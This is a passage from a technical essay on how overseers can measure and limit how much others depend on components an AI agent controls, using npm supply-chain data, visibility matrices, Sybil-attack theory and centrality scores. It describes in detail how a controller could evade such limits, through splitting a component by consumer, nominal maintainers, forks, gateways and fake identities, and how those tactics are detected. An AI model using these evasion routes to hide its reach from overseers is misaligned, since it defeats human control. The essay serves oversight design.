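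In the second case, an agent's operator hands a component to an outside maintainer who does whatever the operator asks. The account changes, and the key and legal owner may change too, but the operator keeps control. An overseer might notice that the operator still pays for the hosting, has kept a password, or writes every change the new maintainer releases.

A real transfer can look the same in the records as the addition of a nominal maintainer, although only after a real transfer does the list of maintainers correctly show a new controller. The maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, gave it to someone who turned out to be an attacker. According to *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), he did so simply because the package was inactive and he no longer needed it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how the attacker then removed him from the list of maintainers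 and became the sole owner of a package on which 5,466 others depended directly or indirectly.

The third case is a fork, a copy of open-source code developed separately from the original. If 40 of X's consumers move to a fork that X's controller has no part in, reliance on that controller really falls to 60. But a controller who forks its own component under a second account is only splitting it by consumer. Some forks copy every change from the original automatically. Their maintainers could refuse a change, but until they do, the original controller decides what their users run.

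The table shows how each sign would classify the three cases, with the correct answer in the last row.

| Sign | Two firms' agents on one model | Component with a nominal maintainer | Independent fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Separate | Together, unless ownership moved | Often together, through copyright |
| Maintainer account | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Signing key | Separate | Separate, if the key is new | Separate |
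| Operator | Separate | Together, if the overseer finds out who directs it | Separate |
| Model weights | Together | No bearing | No bearing |
| Hosting | Together, if they use one host | Together, until it moves | Often together |
| Power to change or withdraw | Separate | Together | Separate |

Only counting by operator gives the right result in all three cases, and identifying the operator in the second takes some investigation. The other signs are still useful as leads. Two components that share a key, a host and an author are probably worth investigating even if their registered owners differ.

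A component can also have more than one controller. Many packages have several maintainers, any of whom can publish a new version, so each of these packages belongs to the controlled set of every one of its maintainers. The company that runs npm can remove any package, so in a sense its controlled set includes all of npm. These overlaps aren't a problem when the overseer starts from a particular controller and asks what it could change or withdraw, but they mean that totals for different controllers can't be added together.

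### Systems that fail together without a common controller

Shared weights are a poor sign of control, but they strongly affect whether two AI systems fail at the same time. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses "substrate" for the technical components that an AI system's behaviour depends on and whose failures it inherits. These are the underlying model (its family and version), the data used to fine-tune and align it, the layer that connects it to tools, the filters and guardrails around it, and the hosting environment. Two systems share a substrate to the extent that they have these components in common.

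Sharing is therefore a matter of degree. A program that calls a large model in the cloud and a device running a smaller model distilled from it share a model family but not a host. Two agents from different vendors may use the same connector software with different models. The paper is concerned with auditing. An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same faults, so the paper grades who controls an auditor separately from what substrate the auditor runs on.

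Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering to estimate how often two systems fail for the same reason. Each shared component c has some probability γ(c) of causing a failure in both systems. The probability that at least one shared component does so is γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γ(c)). If none does, each system can still fail independently, with probability q. The probability that both fail is γ + (1 − γ)q².

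Suppose, using invented figures, that a company uses one AI agent as a backup for another. Each month, there is a 3% chance that a fault in their shared model stops both and a 1% chance that a fault at their shared host does. Each agent also has a 5% chance of failing on its own. Then γ, the chance that a shared fault stops both, is about 4%, and each agent fails in nearly 9% of months. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down in about 0.8% of months. Because they share a model and a host, both are down in about 4.2% of months, so the backup is much less useful than it looks.

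The same reasoning limits the benefit of splitting X by consumer. Five copies protect against a broken machine or a local overload, but they all contain the same code, so a bug in it can stop all five. An overseer can measure this shared risk by calculating a second union, which covers everyone who relies on any component that uses a given model, whoever runs it. It counts the consumers exposed to a flaw in the model, while the union by controller counts those exposed to one party's decisions. Combining the two into one figure would treat two competitors as a single firm because they buy from the same supplier.

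Systems that share no components can still fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their formula assumes no correlation between such systems. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, presumably because some inputs were hard for everyone. They also cite a study of nine language models from seven model families acting as judges, whose verdicts together were worth only about two independent votes. Using a different model for a backup therefore provides some protection, but an overseer shouldn't assume that it makes the backup independent.

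### Reach by maintainer on npm

Zimmermann and colleagues made the main attempt to count by controller across a large network. They used records of 676,539 npm packages and 199,327 maintainers up to April 2018. For each maintainer, they took every package the person could publish, found all the packages that depended on any of these directly or indirectly, and counted each one once. They chose this method because a developer might split functions across many tiny packages and be the only maintainer of all of them.

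They found 391 maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Taking over any one of these accounts could have affected about twice as many packages as the event-stream attack did. The number of maintainers who reached more than ten packages rose from 2,152 to 10,534 over the same period. The average maintainer controlled 2.5 packages in 2012 and almost 4.5 in 2018, so counting by package increasingly understated how much a single maintainer controlled.

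Together, 20 maintainers could reach more than half of the packages on npm. Finding the best 20 would take an impractical amount of computation, so Zimmermann and colleagues built up the group one person at a time, always adding whoever reached the most packages not yet covered. A smaller group might therefore reach just as many. Beyond the first 20, each additional maintainer added little, because most of the packages they reached were already covered. Summing each maintainer's reach separately would have counted those packages again, so the total would have kept rising.

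These figures don't show how much of the reach comes from splitting. The five most influential packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly 20% to 25% of npm, so someone who maintained just one of them would be near the top of the list. The paper doesn't compare each maintainer's union with the reach of that person's most influential package, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of splitting. The figures also count packages, many of which are intermediate dependencies, so they don't give the number of end consumers.

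The average npm package relied on about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the number of unvetted maintainers behind an average package, and that vetting the 300 most important packages would halve the number of unvetted packages. This evidence is indirect, and the two estimates measure different risks, but they suggest that reviewing controllers can be less work than reviewing components one by one.

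The study probably understates how many people have control. It counts only those who can publish on npm, but a package's code is usually hosted on another site, such as GitHub, where contributors without publishing rights can propose changes. If a maintainer accepts and releases a change without noticing that it is harmful, the contributor has influenced every dependent but isn't counted.

### The September 2025 compromise

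An attack on one npm maintainer in 2025 showed the risk of this concentration. Josh Junon, known as Qix, received an email that appeared to come from npm and urged him to update his login details before 10 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he seems to have entered his password and two-factor code on a fake page, which gave the attacker access to his account. On 8 September, the attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages Junon maintained, according to Wiz's *qix npm package supply chain compromise* (2025). They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints messages for programmers. If a website included one of these versions, the code could redirect its visitors' cryptocurrency payments.

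Most reports conveyed the scale of the attack by adding up each package's downloads. BeyondMachines' *major npm supply chain attack compromises 18 popular packages* gave a total of more than 2.6 billion a week, while The Hacker News listed 20 packages with over 2 billion. Older versions of chalk depend on ansi-styles, which depends on color-convert, so installing chalk once can add three downloads to the total. Automated systems also download the same packages every time they rebuild a program. The number of separate projects that relied on Junon's packages must be far smaller, and it can't be worked out from the download figures.

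The packages also differed greatly in popularity. BeyondMachines reports about 371 million weekly downloads for ansi-styles and about 260,000 for backslash. The same login controlled both, but someone reviewing only backslash would have had little reason to worry about who maintained it.

The closest thing to a union is an estimate in *How a Single Compromise Threatened 34% of npm*, by Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain risk software. It estimated that the attack could have affected more than 20 million packages, or about 34% of npm. These figures imply that npm has nearly 60 million packages, but *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* counted 1.5 million in 2021. Exiger probably counted every version of each package separately, which makes the percentage hard to interpret. A share of about that size is still plausible, because the most influential single packages already reached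 up to a quarter of npm in 2018.

Far fewer projects than this actually installed the malicious code. BeyondMachines says the code was discovered at 13:16 UTC, and Wiz reports that Junon had acknowledged the problem and begun cleaning up by around 15:15. Many projects also use a lock file, which fixes the exact version of each package until someone updates the file. A lock file would have protected them from an altered version released that afternoon, but not if the attacker had been able to remove the older versions it names. The number of consumers at risk therefore depends partly on what the controller does, even when the controlled set and its dependents stay the same.

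Wiz also includes several packages from the DuckDB database project in the same incident, which the security firm JFrog reported a day later. If the same attacker was responsible, that person's controlled set briefly extended beyond Junon's account, and nobody could have worked it out from npm's list of maintainers.

### False identities

A controller who wants to stay below a limit may have good reason to hide which components belong together, just as an attacker with stolen passwords has good reason to hide which accounts do. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Computer scientists have studied these attacks mainly in online reputation systems, where a seller might open fake accounts to recommend the real one. The best-known theoretical result is in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005).

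In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) explains the result using a graph where each arrow shows how much one participant trusts another. A reputation function uses this graph to score each participant. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the participants' names. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, is symmetric. In a Sybil attack, a participant creates extra identities, divides the trust it receives from others among them, and adds any arrows it likes between them. A function is rank-sybilproof if no participant can improve its rank this way.

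Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except useless ones that give everybody the same score. Suppose Ann ranks below Bob and can create unlimited fake identities. She can use them to copy the whole network, including Bob, with the same arrows between the copies as between the originals. The fake Bob has the same position in the copy as Bob has in the original, so a symmetric function must give them equal scores. One of Ann's identities is therefore level with Bob. A stronger version of the theorem, also in Loiseau, shows that these functions are still vulnerable if she can add only one identity.

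Asymmetric functions can do better because they treat some participants differently. One type starts from a participant the user already trusts and calculates the maximum flow, the most trust that can pass along the arrows to each of the others. Ann can't raise her score by inventing accounts, because any trust that reaches them has to come through real people who trust her. She may still be able to improve her rank. Another method, PathRank, scores each participant by the best path from the starting point, which protects both scores and ranks.

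The theorem is about participants who want a higher score, whereas X's controller wants a lower one, so it does not prove that a limit on dependents must fail. But a simpler argument from symmetry shows that the overseer needs information about control as well as the graph. Five rival companies with 20 customers each have the same graph, apart from the names, as five copies of X with 20 consumers each. Any symmetric measure computed from the arrows alone must therefore give both cases the same values. Yet one controller could cut off at most 20 consumers in the first case and 100 in the second. Taking the union over a controlled set adds that information about control.

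The theorem applies more directly to someone who wants to push another party's component over a limit. This would be easy on an open registry. Kula and colleagues found an npm package called "everything", which did nothing useful except load as many other packages as it could. It was linked to 22,750 packages and would have added one to the fan-in of each. A person with 26 packages like it could put all of those components over a limit of 25.

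A reviewer can guard against this by counting only dependents that have some independent record of being real. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell services, works similarly. It uses maximum flow to cap a buyer's trust in an unfamiliar seller at the amount the buyer has already placed in sellers it knows from past dealings. However, several sellers may reach this cap and receive equal scores, leaving the buyer no way to choose between them.

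Whether an overseer can rely on information about control depends on who issues the identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises Douceur's earlier result that, except under unrealistic assumptions, Sybil attacks can't be prevented without a central authority to vouch for identities. A company can set up such an authority, requiring every agent to register the accounts and services it creates and refusing network access to any that aren't registered. On npm, where anyone can open an account, a count by controller is only as reliable as the public evidence about who is behind each account. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks and being "trustless", or able to work without a trusted party. A company overseeing its own agents doesn't need to be trustless, so its task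 is much easier.

Looking for suspicious patterns in the graph is less promising. Programs such as SybilGuard and SybilRank rely on fake accounts having few links to real ones and therefore forming a cluster on the edge of the network. Copies of X wouldn't fit that description, because each has 20 real consumers and looks like any other small supplier.

When the evidence about who controls a component is unclear, an overseer needs a default assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the rule "unknown is not independent" to AI auditors, and a similar rule would treat any component that an agent has created or given away as still belonging to that agent until someone shows otherwise. This would catch many nominal maintainers, but it would be unfair to some genuine ones, who would have to prove that they don't take instructions from the previous owner. Friedman and Resnick found a comparable problem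 in online communities where new names are free, because members have to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* also summarises this work.

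## Reach: counting direct and indirect dependents together

Counting each consumer of a controlled set once undoes the effect of splitting, but a count of direct dependents still misses everyone who depends on the set through another firm's gateway. Reach includes them. The reach of a component X is the number of end consumers that depend on it directly or indirectly, meaning that at least one path of arrows leads from each of them to X.

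Reach is measured on the transitive closure of the dependency graph, which has the same components and an arrow from u to v whenever the original graph has a path of any length from u to v. In the closure, every indirect dependent of X is one arrow away from X, so X's reach is the number of arrows into X from end consumers.

### The visibility matrix

In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) wrote the closure as a table of zeros and ones. They began with a first-order matrix, M, with a row and a column for every component. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if i depends directly on j, and 0 otherwise.

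In an example system of five components, end consumers A and B call a gateway G, G calls X, and a third end consumer, C, calls X directly.

| M | A | B | C | G | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying M by itself counts the paths with exactly two arrows. The entry for A and X in M² is the sum of M(A,k) × M(k,X) over every component k. Only k = G gives a nonzero term, 1 × 1, so the entry is 1. The entry for B and X is 1 for the same reason, and all other entries are 0. No path has three arrows, so M³ contains only zeros.

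The visibility matrix V is the sum of these powers and the identity matrix, which is included so that each component counts as depending on itself. Any entry above 1 becomes 1, because it doesn't matter how many paths join two components.

| V | A | B | C | G | X | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
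| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

A column total is a component's visibility fan-in, the number of components that depend on it by any path. A row total is its visibility fan-out, the number it depends on. X has a direct fan-in of 2 and a visibility fan-in of 5. The 5 includes G and X itself, and leaving them out gives X a reach of 3.

Baldwin and colleagues also define a propagation cost for the whole system, which is the sum of the visibility fan-ins divided by N², where N is the number of components. Here it is 11/25, so a change to a randomly chosen component could affect 44% of the system on average. Propagation cost is useful for comparing designs but would make a poor limit, because adding five unconnected components would reduce it to 16/100, or 16%, while A, B and C would rely on X as much as before.

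### Searching backwards from a component

To find only X's reach, an overseer doesn't need the whole matrix. A backward search lists X's direct dependents, then their dependents, and so on, skipping any component already on the list, until a round adds nothing new. In the example, the first round adds C and G, the second adds A and B, and the third adds nothing. The overseer then counts the end consumers on the list.

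The search examines each component and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to their combined number. Computing the full matrix takes much longer. Warshall's algorithm, one of the methods Baldwin and colleagues mention, needs about N³ steps for N components. For the 676,539 npm packages that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the matrix would have about 458 billion cells.

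A search can also start from every component in a controlled set at once. It lists each component only once, so a single pass gives the reach of the whole set without double-counting consumers.

Software can already do similar calculations for source code. SciTools' *Visibility Matrix Cores* describes a commercial tool that reports both direct and visible fan-in for every file in a program. Finding all the dependencies is harder, especially when different firms run the services.

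### What the matrix revealed in real programs

Baldwin and colleagues applied their method to 1,286 releases of 17 software applications, including Linux, the Apache web server and an early Mozilla browser. Each component was a code file. They looked for cyclic groups, in which every file depends directly or indirectly on every other, and called the largest such group in a program its Core.

In 67% of the releases, the Core contained more than 6% of the files and was at least one and a half times as large as the next largest cyclic group. Another 25% were borderline, with Cores containing 4% to 6% of the files. Across the sample, the Core's share of files ranged from 1% to 75%, with a median of 9%.

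Baldwin and colleagues found no pattern in the direct dependencies that reliably showed whether a program had a dominant Core. For example, on a standard measure of how many direct links each part of a program has, the Mozilla release scored 5.39 and a large commercial program scored 4.86. Yet Mozilla's Core contained 33% of its files, while the commercial program's contained only 3.5%.

They did not choose the programs at random, and most were written in C or related languages. Files within one program also probably depend on each other more than services run by separate firms do. However, they cite studies that found a similar structure in the supply network of Japan's electronics industry and in the computer systems of a large financial company.

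### Why a gateway cannot lower reach

Suppose a consumer stops calling X and instead calls a gateway, which calls X. A path of two arrows replaces the direct arrow, so the consumer still counts towards X's reach, as does anyone who relied on X through that consumer. Adding more layers makes the path longer without breaking it. As long as the consumers still need X and the graph includes every dependency, no arrangement of intermediaries can reduce X's reach.

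Reach also includes inherited dependents. As soon as the scheduling program P adopts X, all of P's consumers count towards X's reach. Kashaf and colleagues similarly count indirect users towards a provider's "concentration".

The count has to leave out intermediaries. If X's 100 consumers reach it through ten gateways, X has 110 direct and indirect dependents, but only 100 are end consumers. Counting the gateways would make reliance on X appear to grow when they are added, although X has no new consumers. Merging the ten gateways into one would then appear to reduce reliance, because the count would fall from 110 to 101. The number of end consumers is 100 whether there are ten gateways, one or none.

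This requires a definition of an end consumer. An overseer should decide which systems are end consumers by what they do for people or organisations, and keep that list fixed when the graph around them changes. The simplest definition, any component with no dependents, fails if someone sets up a dashboard that collects data from all 100 consumers. The dashboard would become the only component without dependents, and X's reach would fall from 100 to 1. This definition also excludes every member of a cyclic group, including any that people use directly.

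### What splitting does to reach

Splitting a component by consumer still evades a limit on each component's reach, since each of X's five copies has a reach of only 20. Counting by controller again fixes this, because the five copies together have a reach of 100.

Some kinds of splitting fail to evade even a limit on each component's reach. If a component synchronizes several copies of a database, its reach includes every tool that uses any of the copies. Likewise, facades lower the fan-in of X's pieces, but any piece that all 100 consumers need still has a reach of 100. Splitting lowers per-component reach only when the consumers are divided between the pieces and the pieces share nothing that the limit covers.

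### Optional and essential dependencies

A path of arrows doesn't show how badly a consumer needs X. A help desk might use X to suggest replies that its staff could write themselves, while a payroll program can't run without it, but each adds one to X's reach. Baldwin and colleagues drew an arrow wherever a change to one component might require a change to another, so their matrix shows the most that a change could affect.

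Reach is therefore best treated as an upper bound. If the graph is complete and X has a reach of 12, withdrawing X can stop at most 12 end consumers. A low reach is therefore reassuring, and a high one is a reason to investigate. For a rule that triggers human review, overestimating is better than underestimating, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a component that the rule missed.

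An overseer can get a tighter figure by removing optional arrows before starting the search. If 90 of X's 100 consumers could manage without it, X's reach is 100 but its essential reach is 10. An indirect dependent stays in the essential count only if every arrow on some path from it to X is essential. The consumers' owners should probably label the arrows, because X's controller may have an interest in calling them optional. The labels can still be out of date, and they don't show whether a consumer has a tested fallback.

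### Saturation

In a densely connected system, many components can reach nearly all the others, so reach hardly distinguishes between them. This is unavoidable within a cyclic group, because an outside component that depends on one member also depends indirectly on every other member. Baldwin and colleagues prove that all the members therefore have the same visibility fan-in. They also have the same reach, because the same end consumers depend on each of them, directly or indirectly.

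In the Mozilla release, each of the 561 files in the Core had a visibility fan-in of 1,009, counting the Core itself and 448 files that depended on it. Another 225 files, on which the Core depended, had visibility fan-ins at least that high. Any limit below 1,009 would have flagged nearly half of the program's files, too many for a reviewer to examine one by one.

These flags would not exactly be mistakes, because a change to any of those files could have affected most of the program. But saturation depends a great deal on design, so engineers can reduce it. In December 1998, Mozilla's developers reorganised the program to make it easier for outsiders to work on, and the Core shrank from 680 files to 223, or from 29% of the program to 15%. Baldwin and colleagues also compared five pairs of programs of similar size and purpose, and the open-source program had the smaller Core in every pair.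 In financial software, the Core was 3.4% of the open-source program and 69.6% of the other.

Reach also depends on what counts as one component. Tereshenkov (2025), in *The anatomy of a dependency graph*, gives the example of two packages that share a folder of code, where each package's tests need only one file from the folder, and not the same one. If the whole folder is a single node, a change to either file appears to affect both sets of tests. Large nodes can therefore create paths where there is no actual reliance. Dividing them removes some of the apparent reach, but it also means recording more arrows.

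A better remedy for saturation is to measure change instead of level. For each action an agent proposes, the overseer calculates the reach of the agent's controlled set with and without the action, and applies the limit to the difference. Suppose someone had added a new file to the Mozilla release. With no other files depending on it, its visibility fan-in would have been 1. If a single Core file had then started to call it, the figure would have risen to 1,010. A rule based on change would have caught that decision, even though hundreds of existing files had scores about as high.

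But a measure of change cannot detect deeper reliance by consumers who are already in the count. Suppose 100 consumers use X only to check spelling, and an agent proposes to store all their customer records in it. X's reach would stay at 100, so the measured change would be zero, even though essential reach would rise from 0 to 100. An overseer who measures change therefore also needs to know which arrows are essential.

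### Growth through other people's choices

X's reach can also grow without any action by the agent that runs it. If P's maintainers adopt X on their own initiative, the agent may suddenly exceed a limit. It would be odd to refuse the agent's next plan for that reason, when the plan might add only two consumers.

Measuring the change in reach largely solves this, provided the overseer compares the same moment with and without the action. Comparing reach before and after the action can mislead. Suppose an agent moves thirty tools onto X in the same month that P, which has 100 consumers of its own, adopts X. X's reach rises by 130 over the month, but only 30 of that comes from the agent's plan.

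This approach can miss reach that grows after an agent acts. An agent might persuade P's maintainers to adopt X while P is new and has no consumers, so the change in reach is zero. If P later becomes popular, X gains all of P's consumers, but each chose P for their own reasons, so no single action appears to have a large effect. It can also be unclear whose action it was if an agent writes the change to P and a human maintainer accepts it. Counting that change as the agent's seems reasonable, since the maintainer might never have considered X otherwise.

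So the overseer still needs to check the level of reach from time to time. A large change in reach is a reason to question the proposed action, while a high level is a reason to ask whether people could still do without X, and perhaps to arrange a substitute, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Missing arrows

All these calculations assume that the graph is complete. A missing arrow can distort reach far more than fan-in. If 100 consumers use X through one gateway, and nobody has recorded that the gateway calls X, the graph understates X's direct fan-in by 1 and its reach by 100.

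Some dependency arrows are missing because the surrounding system supplies the component. Tereshenkov describes an application that uses libcurl, a library for transferring data, which needs the encryption library OpenSSL. If the operating system provides OpenSSL, the application's build files may not mention it. Programs also depend on compilers and basic system libraries. A program built with one version of such a library may fail on a computer that has an older one. Some build tools, such as Nix, record the full chain, while others leave out part of it.

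Other dependencies appear only when a program runs. The Python charting package matplotlib selects its drawing software based on the platform and what is available there, so two installations may rely on different components. An AI agent that chooses its tools as it works can create dependencies that were not listed in any file beforehand. X's call log records its direct callers, including any gateway, but not the consumers behind the gateway.

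Bundled code is harder to find because a developer who pastes code from another project may not record where it came from. Missing these copies matters less for estimating lock-in than for security. The original author can't change or withdraw a copy, but the copy keeps any flaws it had when the developer took it.

Companies may also choose not to disclose which AI model a product is built on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting Cursor's traffic and finding the model's identifier in a request.

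Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is only the first stage of training. Cursor later described its method in a paper. It used Kimi's weights again for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

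Until the developer's discovery, a graph drawn from Cursor's public statements would have left all of Composer 2's users out of Kimi's reach. Those users were exposed to any flaws that Composer 2 had inherited from Kimi, but probably not to Moonshot's later decisions. Kimi's weights are openly available, so Moonshot can't switch off a copy that Cursor has already downloaded and trained further. If Cursor had been passing requests to a model on Moonshot's servers, the same omission would have hidden a supplier that could cut off every user. The discovery also took some luck, since a less revealing identifier might not have exposed the link to Kimi.

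### What bills of materials record

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. US guidance from 2021 asked only for top-level dependencies. On 29 July 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from more than a dozen countries replaced that guidance with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which asks for every component, including indirect dependencies. The list should also name each component's producer and show which components others need in order to operate. Copied code counts as a dependency too, and whoever writes the list may record it as one.

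The guidance creates no new legal duties, although CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to provide an SBOM. It also leaves gaps that matter for services run by AI agents. CISA has not settled what extra information an SBOM for an online service needs, or how often the provider should update it when the software changes constantly. The guidance also includes no way to check that an SBOM is complete, as TechInformed reports in *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. CISA suggests that organisations could look for unlisted components with tools that analyse finished programs.

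For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a separate set of minimum elements in May. These include each model's producer and its lineage, meaning any earlier model its makers fine-tuned or distilled it from. An accurate list for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5. The elements also cover training data, the tools a system uses and its connections to outside services. They are voluntary. The group decided against a separate entry for a system's level of autonomy, partly because countries may deal with that in other ways.

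Even a perfect SBOM lists only what one product depends on, which corresponds to a row of the visibility matrix. X's reach comes from a column, so an overseer of X needs a list from every possible consumer. A company can demand these lists for its own internal systems, but outside customers may have no reason to share theirs. SBOMs also list each component's producer, which may not be the party that can now change or withdraw it.

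In the 2026 guidance, CISA now wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, so a gap no longer looks like the absence of a dependency. An overseer can then calculate a range for X's reach. Suppose that, of 100 possible consumers, 60 have lists that show a path to X, 25 have apparently complete lists that don't, and 15 have lists with unknown or withheld entries. X's reach is between 60 and 75 if the 25 lists are accurate. A short planned outage of X, like the ones Google uses before it retires a system, would help show whether any of those 25 consumers rely on it.

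## Centrality scores: weighting dependents by importance and distance

Reach counts each end consumer once, so a hospital adds no more than a hobby project, and a consumer four links away adds as much as one that calls the component directly. Every member of a cyclic group also has the same reach. Centrality scores, which network researchers use to rank nodes by importance, instead weight each dependent by its distance from the component, its own importance, or both.

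Was and Skibski report in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) that there are more than a hundred centrality measures. Two of the best known, Katz centrality and PageRank, follow dependencies through intermediaries, so they could in principle detect reliance that direct fan-in misses.

### Katz centrality

Katz proposed his measure in 1953. It is a count of all the paths that lead into a node, in which longer paths count for less, as Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, explain. For a component v,

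K(v) = βP₁(v) + β²P₂(v) + β³P₃(v) + …

Here P₁(v) is the number of paths of one arrow that end at v, P₂(v) is the number of paths of two arrows, and so on. These are the column totals for v in M, M² and the later powers that make up the visibility matrix. The attenuation factor β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a direct dependent adds 0.5 to the score, a dependent behind one intermediary adds 0.25, and a dependent behind two adds 0.125. (Boldi and Vigna also give every node 1 point for itself, which the figures below leave out.)

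If all 100 consumers of component X call it directly, X scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. If they call it through ten gateways, the gateways add 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the consumers add 100 × 0.25 = 25, for a total of 30. With one gateway, the total is 0.5 + 25 = 25.5. Moving the consumers behind a single gateway cuts the score almost in half, although all of them still rely on X.

One argument for attenuation is that distant consumers may need X less. Suppose each arrow has an independent 50% chance of being essential. Then we would expect 50 of the 100 direct consumers to need X, but only 25 of the 100 behind a gateway, because both arrows on the path have to be essential. But a gateway that only forwards requests to X always needs X, so its arrow to X should not halve the expected number. The formula nevertheless applies the same factor to every arrow.

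β determines how far the score departs from a plain count. When β is close to 0, longer paths hardly matter and components rank almost exactly by direct fan-in. When β is 1 and the graph has no cycles, the score is the total number of paths into X, which can exceed the number of dependents because a consumer with several paths counts several times. With β at 0.5, if the 100 consumers each connect through two gateways so that one can take over from the other, X scores 51 instead of 25.5, even though the same 100 consumers rely on it.

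Cycles limit the choice of β because a path can go round a cycle forever. The sum is finite only if β is less than 1/λ, where λ is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, the rate at which the number of paths grows with their length. For ten services that all call one another, λ is 9, so β must be below 1/9. If X has a group like that among its dependents, an overseer might have to set β to 0.1. The 100 direct consumers would then give X a score of 10, and moving them behind one gateway would cut that score to 1.1.

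### PageRank

Researchers have applied PageRank to scientific journals, proteins and tennis players as well as web pages. Was and Skibski define it by the equation

R(v) = b(v) + a × Σ R(u)/n(u),

where the sum runs over the direct dependents u of v. R(u) is the score of a dependent and n(u) is the number of its outgoing arrows, which on a dependency graph is the number of components it depends on directly. The damping factor a is the share of its score that each component passes on. The base weight b(v) is what v has before anyone depends on it. The figures here use a = 0.85 and b = 0.15 for every component.

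Each component divides 85% of its score equally among its suppliers. The same score can be pictured as a walk in which a person starts at a random component and repeatedly moves to a random supplier of the current component, with a 15% chance of stopping at each step. A component's score is proportional to how many times the person visits it on average.

A consumer with no dependents of its own scores 0.15. If 100 such consumers depend on X and nothing else, X scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9. If the consumers instead reach X through ten gateways, with ten consumers per gateway, each gateway scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.15 = 1.425, and X scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 1.425, or about 12.3. If all 100 go through one gateway, X scores about 11.1.

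Gateways lower PageRank much less than Katz centrality only because PageRank's damping factor, 0.85, is larger than the β of 0.5 used for Katz centrality. Boldi and Vigna point out that the two measures differ only by a constant factor and by PageRank's division of each component's score among its suppliers. In these layouts every component has at most one supplier, so the division has no effect. With a β of 0.85, Katz centrality falls in almost the same proportion as PageRank, from 85 to about 81 with ten gateways and 73 with one.

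Each consumer's score is divided among its dependencies, so X's score falls when its consumers have other dependencies. If each of the 100 consumers calls X directly and also lists nine other components, each passes a tenth as much to X, and X's score drops from 12.9 to about 1.4. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the consumers rely on X any less. A payroll program still stops when its tax service stops, however many charting or logging packages it has added.

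Was and Skibski make a distinction that helps explain this result. Katz centrality suits processes that spread along all connections at once, as a virus does, while PageRank suits those that follow one connection at a time, like a reader clicking links or money changing hands. Dependence is closer to the first kind, because a program that needs ten components needs all ten at once.

An overseer who uses PageRank should also check which version the software computes. Many versions make the base weights add up to a fixed total, so each component's base is 0.15/N in a network of N components. In a network of X and 100 direct consumers, X would score 0.128. Adding 1,000 unrelated components would reduce that to 0.012 without any change to X. A component at the bottom of a dependency graph has no outgoing arrows, and Boldi and Vigna add that programs differ in how they treat such nodes, which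 affects the scores.

The base weights are the most useful thing PageRank adds to reach, and Katz centrality can use them too. An overseer could give the Pentagon a larger weight than a florist and give intermediaries a weight of zero. X would then score about 11.0 whether its consumers used one gateway or ten. But reach can use weights too, if the overseer adds up the end consumers' weights instead of counting the consumers.

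### Testing the scores against each route

One way to set a score limit that makes the comparison fair is to use the score of a component with exactly 25 direct consumers that depend on nothing else. That score is 12.5 for Katz centrality and about 3.3 for PageRank. The table shows the score of X in each layout, or of each piece when the controller has split X.

| Layout | Direct fan-in | Reach | Katz | PageRank |
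|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 direct consumers (the limit) | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 direct consumers | 100 | 100 | 50 | 12.9 |
| Ten gateways | 10 | 100 | 30 | 12.3 |
| One gateway | 1 | 100 | 25.5 | 11.1 |
| One popular product with ten dependencies | 1 | 100 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
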